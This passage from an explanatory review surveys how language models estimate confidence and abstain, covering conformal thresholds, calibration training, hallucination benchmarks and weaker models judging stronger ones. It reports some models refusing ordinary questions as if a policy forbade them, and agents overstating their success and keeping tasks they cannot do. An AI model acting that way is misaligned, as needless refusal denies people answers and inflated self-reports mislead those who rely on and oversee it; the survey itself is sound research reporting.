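1. Set aside some patients whose results are known and whom the model has not seen in training, say 99 of them.
2. Give each a score, which is the gap between the model's prediction and the true result.
3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest, $q$. With $n$ patients and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the rank to take is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.
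4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus $q$.

This works because, if all the patients come from the same source, the new patient's gap is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1st to 100th when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest, and in that case the range contains the true result.

This argument holds for any model, good or bad. A good model might give a $q$ of 3 points of blood pressure and a useless one a $q$ of 30, but both ranges are right 95 percent of the time. The minimum number of labelled patients needed for a finite range at the 95 percent level doesn't depend on the model either. It is 19, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores.

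### Choosing when to abstain

A chatbot usually has to give one answer or none, so a range is not much use. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the labelled cases to choose a threshold $\lambda$ for abstaining. The model answers the same question several times, and the score is the number of other answers that agree with the chosen one. If the score is below $\lambda$, the model abstains.

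Let $W(\lambda)$ be the number of wrong answers the model would give on $n$ labelled questions at that threshold. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{W(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

With 99 labelled questions and an $\alpha$ of 10 percent, the threshold must let through no more than nine wrong answers. The chance of a wrong answer to a new question is then at most 10 percent. The proof works because raising the threshold can remove wrong answers but never add any.

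However, the 10 percent is a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. A model that answers only 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 of those 20 wrong meets the target, although its selective error is 50 percent.

Selective error is harder to control because raising the threshold removes right answers as well as wrong ones, so the error rate among the remaining answers can go up or down. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) uses a reformulation from an earlier method, LEC, that scores each wrong answer as $1-\alpha$, each right answer as $-\alpha$ and each abstention as 0. If the model answers any questions, its selective error is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the average score is zero or less. At a target of 10 percent, nine right answers offset one wrong one. OpenAI's proposed exam scoring has the same ratio at a confidence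 target of 90 percent.

LEC chooses the most permissive threshold that passes this test on the labelled questions, with a small safety margin. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a case with 25 labelled questions where the true selective error is about 20.8 percent, above the target of 20 percent. This happens because the method tries many thresholds, and some pass by luck.

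*COIN* (2025) computes an upper limit on the selective error that holds with high probability. Lin and Dong give a weaker guarantee, which holds only as the number of labelled questions grows without limit. At a target error of 15 percent, their method had an average selective error of 14.3 percent with 46.2 percent coverage on conversational questions, and 13.8 percent with 58.7 percent coverage on medical ones.

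Wang and colleagues use two batches of labelled questions. They use the first to find a threshold that is safe by a margin. They may then use the second to relax that threshold, but only far enough to admit a limited number $h$ of further labelled questions. Suppose the target is 20 percent, the second batch has 999 questions, and the average loss at the first threshold is −0.08. A new question has at most an $h/1000$ chance of falling in the added region, and a wrong answer there adds 0.8 to the loss. The average therefore stays below zero if $h$ is less than about 100.

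### The same guarantee with different coverage

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, and its confidence score is unrelated to which answers are right. About 30 percent of the answers above any threshold are then wrong. If 400 answers pass, for example, about 280 are right and 120 are wrong. The model can therefore meet a 90 percent accuracy target only by abstaining on every question. It could still be perfectly calibrated by reporting 70 percent confidence every time, much as forecaster A always said 60 percent.

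Now suppose the score divides the questions into two halves, and the model gets 480 right in the upper half and 220 in the lower. It is still right 700 times, but if it answers only the upper half, 96 percent of its answers are right. It can also answer about 65 questions from the lower half before its selective error reaches 10 percent, which gives a coverage of about 56 percent.

A perfect score would rank all 700 right answers above all the wrong ones. The model could then give those 700 answers and 77 wrong ones, for a coverage of 77.7 percent. So a model with 70 percent accuracy can have any coverage from zero to 77.7 percent under the same guarantee. The model's accuracy sets that upper limit, and how close its coverage gets to the limit depends on how well its score separates right answers from wrong ones.

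Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, show how much a better score can help. They trained a small network to read a language model's internal activations and estimate, at each step of its reasoning, the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls too low, the model stops and abstains, which also saves computation. Phi-3 correctly answered 16 percent of difficult mathematics problems from OlympiadBench. When it abstained on 90 percent of the problems, 64 percent of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34 percent for the other methods they tested. For a version of Qwen2.5, the share of given answers that were right rose from 43 to 91 percent.

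At a target of 90 percent accuracy, Qwen2.5 could therefore answer about a tenth of the problems, while Phi-3 would have to abstain even more often. Phi-3's improvement also came with fewer right answers, about six per 100 problems instead of 16. These accuracies are measured, not guaranteed, and the paper's proofs that its stopping rule beats the alternatives assume perfect estimates.

Wang and colleagues measured coverage, or how many questions a model could answer, under a guarantee. The table shows their results for four models at a target selective error of 20 percent.

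| Benchmark | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.4% | 39.0% | 5.8% | 23.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 77.5% | 60.7% | 70.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.8% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 99.8% |

In both families, the larger model has higher coverage on every benchmark. But coverage on TriviaQA is very low partly because the method is conservative. With LEC, whose guarantee can fail, the smallest model answered 34.7 percent of the TriviaQA questions with a measured selective error of 19.9 percent. Learn Then Test, an older method with a different kind of guarantee, also kept more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons.

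### Removing doubtful claims from a longer answer

A longer answer may contain both true and false claims, so abstaining on the whole answer would discard the true ones. Conformal factuality removes only the doubtful claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for models that answer with the help of a reference text. A program splits each answer into separate claims and scores them. For each labelled question, it finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. With 99 labelled questions and a target of 90 percent, it uses the 90th smallest of these thresholds for new questions. At least 90 percent of the filtered answers should contain no false claims.

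An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen and colleagues found that at high target levels, many of the filtered answers were empty or too vague to be useful. Filtering also can't add anything the original answer lacked.

Small models trained to judge whether one text supports another did the scoring at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, the experiments supplied reference texts that were sufficient to answer the questions, so they tested how well a model compares texts, not whether it can recognize gaps in its own knowledge.

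### An average is not a promise to each person

The doctor's ranges are right for 95 percent of patients on average, but as Barber and colleagues point out, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25. If these patients made up 4 percent of the total, the average would still be 95 percent if the ranges were right for 99 percent of everyone else.

Each patient would prefer a 95 percent guarantee for people exactly like them. Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that if patients' characteristics vary continuously, any method that gives this guarantee for every possible source of data must produce ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient. No earlier patient was exactly like the new one, so the data can't rule out that the drug works quite differently for them. For a yes/no question, the equivalent of an infinite range is the answer "yes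 or no", which is an abstention.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, with 95 percent accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. Requiring 99.5 percent accuracy overall achieves this. At most 0.5 percent of patients then get a wrong range, so even if they all belong to the same tenth of the population, 95 percent of that group get a right one. This makes the ranges much wider, and they proved that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee must cover every group of that size and every source of data.

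The guarantee becomes practical again if it covers only a limited collection of groups, such as age bands. For each new patient, the doctor computes $q$ for each group the patient belongs to and uses the largest. As with multicalibration, richer collections of groups require more labelled cases. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome at each individual input (for a yes/no question, the probability of "yes").

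The guarantee also averages over the possible sets of labelled cases, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues discuss stricter versions that hold for, say, 95 percent of such sets. With 1,000 labelled questions and a 10 percent limit on wrong answers, the rule based on averages allows up to 99 wrong answers among them. A standard version with 95 percent confidence allows up to 61, so the model has to abstain more often.

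### The need for labelled mistakes

If the labelled set contained only right answers, every threshold would appear to have a selective error of zero, so someone has to find and mark wrong answers too. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved that even a detector with unlimited time and computing power has a similar need.

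Karbasi and colleagues studied a detector that must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether a language model ever says anything false. The detector receives an endless stream of true statements, can check whether the language model would make any given statement, and has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. They proved that the detector can succeed exactly when a learner could eventually work out from the true statements alone which world it is in. Learning theorists have known since the work of E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin that such learning is impossible for most collections of worlds.

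Suppose the statements are numbered from 1 and the language model makes all of them. Either every statement is true, or only those up to some unknown number are. An opponent can defeat any detector by showing it statement 1 repeatedly until it reports that the model hallucinates. If that report never comes, the opponent can declare that only statement 1 is true, which makes the detector wrong. If it does come, the opponent moves on to statement 2 and does the same, then statement 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every statement is true, yet the detector has reported hallucination infinitely many times. The examples shown so far can't distinguish a false statement from a true one that hasn't appeared yet.

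Labels make detection easy. If the stream contains every statement, marked true or false, the detector can classify the model as reliable until it receives a statement marked false that the model would produce. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection with labelled mistakes is possible for every countable collection of worlds.

The result covers only whether a model ever says anything false, and it allows the detector to take arbitrarily long. Conformal methods need only an error rate, which they can estimate from a modest random sample. But both approaches need somebody who can recognise a wrong answer.

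### When the questions change

Conformal guarantees also require the new cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee for filtered answers failed when the questions changed or when the researchers added misleading material. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a program that learned to find abnormalities in lung scans from before 2019. It may miss the signs of COVID-19 because none of its training scans contained them.

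They designed a model of learning, called PQ learning, for such cases. The learner gets labelled examples from a source $P$ and unlabelled test cases from another source $Q$, which may be completely different. The right answers must follow the same rule in both. The learner may reject any case it finds unfamiliar, and it has to meet two conditions:

- it gives wrong answers on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases from $Q$;
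- it rejects at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases from $P$.

The second condition is about $P$ because the cases from $Q$ might all be unfamiliar, and the learner should then reject all of them. But the rejection rate on $Q$ can exceed the rate on $P$ by at most the statistical distance between the two sources. If half the test cases come from the old source and half are entirely new, that distance is 0.5. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 percent, the learner then rejects at most 51 percent of the test cases.

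Goldwasser and colleagues show that the learner needs both the right to reject and the unlabelled test cases. Without rejection, it would have to guess about cases unlike anything it has seen. Without the test cases, an opponent who found a single mistake could repeat it indefinitely. Seeing the whole batch lets the learner treat a thousand similar unusual scans as suspicious, even though one alone may look normal.

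The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on nearly all the training cases but disagrees on many test cases. The training data can't show which is right about those test cases, so the algorithm rejects all of them. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. In a handwriting experiment, a simplified variant trained on lower-case letters rejected mostly capitals when tested on a mixture of both.

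Protection against change requires more examples. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the possible rules, the largest number of cases they can label in every possible way. With $n$ examples, an ordinary learner can reach an error of about $d/n$, while a PQ learner can guarantee only about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If $d$ is 10 and $n$ is 100,000, these errors are 0.01 percent and 1 percent, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

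### How much computation it takes to recognise the unfamiliar

Rejectron also needs a method for finding the rule with the fewest errors on any set of examples, which is often infeasible. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, proved that a reliable learner is enough. This is the kind of learner from the previous section that can answer "unknown" on noisy cases.

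The Slice-and-Dice algorithm trains a classifier and splits the cases into two slices, those the classifier labels "yes" and those it labels "no". Within each slice, it trains a reliable learner to tell test cases from training cases and rejects whatever the learner marks as a test case. In the "no" slice, the true rule could be used to pick out test cases, because it would mark exactly the cases that the classifier gets wrong, and hardly any of those are training cases. The learner must avoid marking training cases as test cases, because the algorithm would then reject familiar cases.

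Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any PQ learner can be turned into a reliable learner, so the two tasks are equivalent in difficulty. They give evidence that both are harder than ordinary learning without noise and easier than agnostic learning. For example, rules of the form "yes if all of these conditions hold" are easy to learn from clean data, but a PQ learner for them would solve the decades-old open problem of learning rules that combine several such lists of conditions with "or". So protection against changed data can require far more computation as well as more examples.

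Accepting or rejecting a whole batch of test cases at once is no easier than judging them one at a time, if the learner must cope with every possible source of training data. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. When a learner rejects a batch, it has detected some difference between the test and training cases. Klivans and colleagues turn that difference into a weak test for single cases and combine many weak tests into a strong one. Rejecting batches is therefore hard even for halfspaces, rules that divide the cases with a flat boundary.

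More labels can replace some of this computation. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns halfspaces and rejects individual cases, provided the learner can request labels for cases it chooses before it sees the test data. Assumptions about the training data also help. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient methods for several kinds of rule when the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a classifier with a polynomial, then filters out test cases where its low training error might not hold.

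Noisy labels make the problem harder still. Earlier definitions for noisy data let the learner's error be three times that of the best rule, even without a change in the data. If the best rule was wrong on 10 percent of cases, the learner could be wrong on 30 percent. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) proposes a stricter standard, which becomes ordinary multiaccuracy when the test and training data match. Meeting this standard or else detecting a change is at least as hard as agnostic learning, because a learner that does so can also be used for agnostic learning.

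*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees $T$ cases one at a time, some of them inserted by an opponent. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the case was an ordinary one. If the learner knows the source of the ordinary cases, then with $d = 10$ and a million cases it makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two needless abstentions. If it doesn't know the source and the opponent plans all the insertions in advance, the best balance is about $\sqrt{dT}$ mistakes and as many needless abstentions, or roughly 3,000 of each, ignoring constants. The learner can then make fewer mistakes only by making more needless abstentions.

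The cautious learner from the previous section answers only where all the surviving rules agree. It keeps its guarantee when the source of the cases changes, though it may answer a smaller share of them. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to opponents who alter individual cases. Its learner states how far someone could have altered a case without making the answer wrong.

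Most of these results assume that the right answers follow a rule from a known, limited class. Nobody can list such a class for everything people ask a chatbot. A developer who relies on a conformal threshold therefore has to collect and label new examples when the questions change.

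## What tests of language models show

OpenAI supports its argument with results from two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for language models.

| Model | Abstains | Right | Wrong | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

The first model gives about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, and its accuracy is only two percentage points lower. If it had skipped questions at random, it would have lost about half of its right answers. Its abstentions therefore seem well chosen, provided that both models could answer about the same number of questions correctly. But more than half of the answers it gives are wrong. Under OpenAI's proposed scoring rule with a confidence target of 50 percent, it would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51, while a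 program that always abstained would score 0.

So two models with similar knowledge can behave very differently when they don't know something. The comparison doesn't show why, because the models differ in many ways. An experiment that trains one model with different rewards is more informative.

### Training a small model to state its confidence

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many problems and makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. The usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so admitting doubt earns no reward.

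The first attempt used OpenAI's scoring rule directly, with a random confidence target in each prompt, but it failed. The model abstained about equally often whatever the target was, and it abstained too much even at a target of zero, where a wrong guess has no penalty.

The version that worked makes the model state a confidence $p$ with every answer. A separate rule then withholds the answer if $p$ is below the target. Wu and colleagues rescaled the reward and averaged it over all targets from 0 to 1. With $v=1$ for a right answer and $v=0$ for a wrong one, the result is

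$$R = 2pv - p^2 = v-(p-v)^2,$$

which is the usual reward minus a Brier penalty. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the model does best to report its true chance $q$ of being right. Its expected reward is then $q^2$, so it also earns more by being right more often. It can't exploit the rule by giving wrong answers with 0 percent confidence, because that earns nothing. Damani and colleagues had already replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a proper scoring rule in 2025, and Wu and colleagues cite their work as evidence that this can improve calibration without harming reasoning.

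Another version takes its confidence from the critic, a second network that this kind of training already uses to predict the reward. Because the critic is trained to minimise squared error, its prediction at the end of an answer can serve as a probability that the answer is right.

The study measures calibration error and separation, which are easy to confuse. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, smoothed over similar confidence levels. Separation, which statisticians call AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

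Training used about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems that specialists had revised so that models could not have memorised them.

| Model on BeyondAIME | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| with the usual reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
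| with the confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| with the critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

After training, the small model was about as well calibrated as GPT-5 and much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, although it solved far fewer problems. The training did not lower its accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can give reliable confidence estimates in a field without being among the best in it. However, the small model was trained on exactly this task, while the larger models were only prompted for their confidence. Nobody knows how well GPT-5 would do after the same training.

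Wu and colleagues also trained versions that state a confidence for each step of a solution. Only the final answers had labels, so the training combined the steps' confidences into one number, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. Multiplying lets a model stay overconfident about every step. Ten steps at 80 percent each give 11 percent overall, which may be a fair estimate for a wrong solution but doesn't show where the mistake is. Taking the lowest worked better, with a separation of 0.788 for single steps, compared with 0.741 for multiplying.

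### A matching error that means little

The small model's practice problems were all mathematical, but Wu and colleagues describe its calibration error on SimpleQA's factual questions as on par with those of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 | 0.762 |
| with the confidence reward | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 | 0.341 |
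| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.436 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 | 0.327 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.178 |

The small model is overconfident, rather than reporting low confidence on everything as forecaster A would. It is right 5.8 percent of the time and has a calibration error of 0.459, so its stated confidence must average around 50 percent. Gemini-2.5-Pro has nearly the same error, but this is a coincidence: it is right about half the time, with a stated confidence of almost 100 percent. Grok-4's error is a third lower than the small model's, and GPT-5's is almost 80 percent lower.

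A program that always reported 5.8 percent confidence would have a calibration error of about zero and a Brier score of 0.055, far better than any model in the table. The trained model would also be a poor guide in practice. Wu and colleagues report that if it answers whenever its confidence is at least 50 percent, it makes the right choice about whether to answer 54 percent of the time. This means that at least 89 percent of its answers would be wrong.

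The training did improve separation on a subject the model had not practised, raising it from 0.561 to 0.704. That score is higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro's and Grok-4's but well below GPT-5's. So the small model has some information about which of its factual answers are right, and marking a few hundred answers would correct its main fault, as it would forecaster C's.

Even with its confidence numbers corrected, though, the model would have few answers it could give confidently. If the confidences of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with a separation of 0.704 and 5.8 percent of answers right, then only about a fifth of the 5 percent of answers with the highest confidence would be right. Wu and colleagues prefer to measure separation because it doesn't depend on accuracy, which makes it fair for comparing models of different strength. For the same reason, it doesn't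 show how many answers a user can rely on.

They conclude that calibration takes significantly less computation than accuracy, as OpenAI had stated. The mathematics results support this for a model trained on labelled problems from the same field. The SimpleQA results show that the ranking of answers carries over to a new field better than the percentages do.

### Calibration as a by-product

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger language models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which suggested that self-knowledge grows with capability. In *LITCAB*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) found more mixed results in models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Within a family, larger models were better calibrated when answers were short phrases, but not necessarily when answers were sentences or paragraphs. Across families, GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters,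 was often better calibrated than much larger and more accurate models.

Testing is difficult partly because a model's confidence is hard to define. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read off the probability the model gives to each letter. On an open question, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so the probability of either string alone understates the model's confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group had the right answer.

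One study included more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. These results undermine the idea that calibration in general requires a large model, though they don't contradict the 2022 finding, because the two studies measure different things.

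The explanation extends the argument in OpenAI's paper about the slope of the loss. If a model gives 70 percent of its probability to "Paris"-type answers on questions where such answers are right only 60 percent of the time, lowering that probability to 60 percent would reduce its loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that no such improvement remains exactly when the model is perfectly calibrated over meanings.

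But a language model writes one token at a time, so it can make the adjustment only if it can predict from the question alone how likely it is to end up giving each answer, whether or not that answer is right. If it can, the adjustment takes only a small extra circuit. To test this, researchers trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. The models whose answers were easy to predict were also the well-calibrated ones.

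Like OpenAI's argument, this one assumes without proof that training finds every easy improvement. It also applies only to questions like those in the training text. It would not cover a test built from common misconceptions, for example, because much of the training text repeats them.

If the account is right, a base model needs almost nothing beyond its ordinary training to become calibrated, and no labels other than the text itself. Measuring its confidence takes more work, because it requires 50 answers to each question and, for most open answers, another language model to group them.

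### How later training disturbs it

Developers turn base models into chatbots by training them further, often with rewards for right answers or for answers that people prefer. Suppose a base model gives one answer to a question 60 percent of the time, and such answers are right 60 percent of the time. A reward for right answers is highest if the model always gives its most likely answer. All 50 samples then agree, so its measured confidence is 100 percent, although it is still right only 60 percent of the time.

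The experiments match this prediction. Many chat models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example conversations were better calibrated, while a version then trained on people's preferences was much worse. Imitation uses the same kind of loss as ordinary training, so there is no theoretical reason to expect it to harm calibration. But it can, and Liu and colleagues had earlier found that the chat model Vicuna-13B was less well calibrated than the model it came from.

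Letting a model reason before it answers also disturbs calibration, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its final answer until it has done the work. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 go wrong in different ways, the most common answer is right but the measured confidence is only 60 percent. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that reasoning is useful because it finds answers the model could not have produced at once, and that this same property removes the calibration that otherwise arises automatically.

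Developers can try to restore calibration afterwards. *LITCAB* does this by adding a single layer with less than 2 percent as many parameters as the model. The layer lowered the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 30 percent. Unlike a simple rescaling of the confidences, it can also change which answers rank highest.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compares two approaches using Qwen3-14B on factual questions. One trains the model to answer or abstain. The other leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. The baseline prompts the original model to judge whether its own answer is true, then uses 500 labelled examples to convert the response into a probability.

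On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector raised the average share of questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. For every 100 questions, users would see about 26 right answers instead of 16. The selector learned from 8,000 labelled answers to 2,000 questions, on a single small computer. The changes to the model's own training gave no consistent gains, but that training used only 504 questions, so this result doesn't refute the findings of Wu and colleagues.

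The selector's success did not carry over to a second set of questions, NQ-Open. It did better than the baseline there but scored below a program that always abstains. Terven and colleagues had not recalibrated it for the new questions, so they could not tell from this score alone whether the selector ranked answers poorly or its threshold was badly placed.

### Abstention by the newest models

Most users see only an answer or an "I don't know", never a probability. *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests when models give each response. It uses 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and each model is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination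 rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model does not get right.

In November 2025 only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. Among models with published sizes, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall.

However, a low hallucination rate can make a model look more honest without its answers being more reliable. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 81 percent, while Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16 percent and a hallucination rate of only 26 percent. If we leave out partly correct answers, we can calculate from these figures that GPT-5 was wrong in about 56 percent of the answers it gave, and Haiku in about 58 percent. Haiku abstained far more often, but the answers it gave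 were no more reliable.

The newest models do much better. The table shows November 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and values calculated from them, again leaving out partly correct answers.

| Model | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | 11% | about 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 70% | about 24% |

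The best net score a year earlier was 4.8, on an easier set of questions. Both models can correctly answer far more questions than those of 2025 could, but they differ greatly in how they respond to questions they can't answer. Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than the other model, but also nearly five times as many wrong ones.

Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous flagship, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Carbon is substantially better than Argon at coding and knowledge work but has a higher hallucination rate. Argon's net score is no higher than 46, which puts its accuracy at 48 percent or less, so it avoids errors partly by answering fewer questions. The most accurate model and the one with the lowest hallucination rate were also different in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis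 listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate, at 57 percent, and a version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 percent.

Leaked questions probably don't explain these results. A model that had memorised the answers to a published test would appear both knowledgeable and good at judging which questions it can answer. But Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of their questions, and across 86 models in October 2026, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

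### Abstention as a habit

A model may abstain because it detects that it doesn't know, or because its training made it cautious about everything. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two models of similar size that gave acceptable answers to the same share of questions, 38.8 percent. Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to 30 percent and abstained on the rest, while Gemma-2-9B gave wrong answers to 58.7 percent and hardly ever abstained. The benchmark rates the two as equally knowledgeable, but Llama may know some of the answers it withheld, and how many can't be determined from these figures.

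*Know2Guess* (2026) includes both questions that a model should answer and questions on which it should abstain, so it can show whether a model abstains selectively. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question in the second category but also on 36 percent of those in the first, so its perfect result on the second is not evidence of perfect self-knowledge. Model size explains little of the variation in results. Llama-3-8B, which has the same number of parameters as Qwen3-8B, abstained on only 11 percent of the questions that called for it. The highest overall score went to a model with 9 billion parameters, slightly ahead of one with 24 billion, although the difference is within the margin of error.

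The smallest Qwen model in the test, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused 67 percent of questions as if a safety policy forbade an answer. Counting these refusals as "I don't know" would make the model appear to admit uncertainty very often. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that benchmarks should score abstentions due to low confidence separately from policy refusals.

Some questions can't be answered, however much one knows, because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of this kind, and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them 24 percent worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science. Ravikumar notes that this average comes from only two pairs of models. It also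 predates the newest models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning training today.

A model that fails to abstain may still have detected that a problem is unsolvable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states reflected whether a problem was solvable, even when the models went on to give an answer. In such cases the model has the information but lacks an incentive to act on it. This fault is the easiest to correct by rewarding abstention, and it is also the least informative about whether self-knowledge is hard to acquire.

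### Predicting success on longer tasks

Factual questions test memory, but people increasingly give language models tasks that take many steps, such as fixing software. A model can estimate its limits on these tasks only by predicting how well its own work will go.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested overestimated how likely it was to succeed. Most could still tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in Anthropic's Claude family. On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, and models trained to reason did no better than the others.

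Language models can greatly overestimate their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had finished its tasks estimated its chance of success at 77 percent on average, but it had succeeded on only 22 percent of them. That 55-point gap means a Brier score of at least 0.30, whatever the individual forecasts were. A user who knew only the model's track record and always forecast 22 percent would have scored 0.17, which is better than the model's score after doing the work.

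Overconfidence matters most when a model must decide whether to do a task or hand it over. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models this choice before they started each task. The models kept more tasks than they could solve, and some kept nearly all the tasks. According to the paper, keeping the right number would not be enough, because a model could still keep the wrong ones.

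Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly sensible given their own estimates, so the poor choices came mainly from the estimates. When the models could see their earlier failures on similar tasks, some became less overconfident and made significantly better decisions, while others did not change. Those that improved needed only a graded record of past attempts, not more skill at the tasks. Kruger and Dunning's untrained students never received this kind of feedback.

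## A weak judge that may decline to rule

Models that misjudge their own work would be less of a problem if another model checked it and could tell which of its verdicts to trust. This suggests a hopeful argument about overseers that are less capable than the systems they judge:

1. The judge can estimate how likely each of its verdicts is to be right.
2. It declines to rule when that estimate is too low.
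3. The cases it declines go to a better judge.
4. Therefore, the verdicts that come out of the process are trustworthy.

Each of the three premises holds in some published experiments. But the conclusion also requires that the new cases resemble the ones used to measure the judge's reliability.

### A cheap judge with an honest estimate

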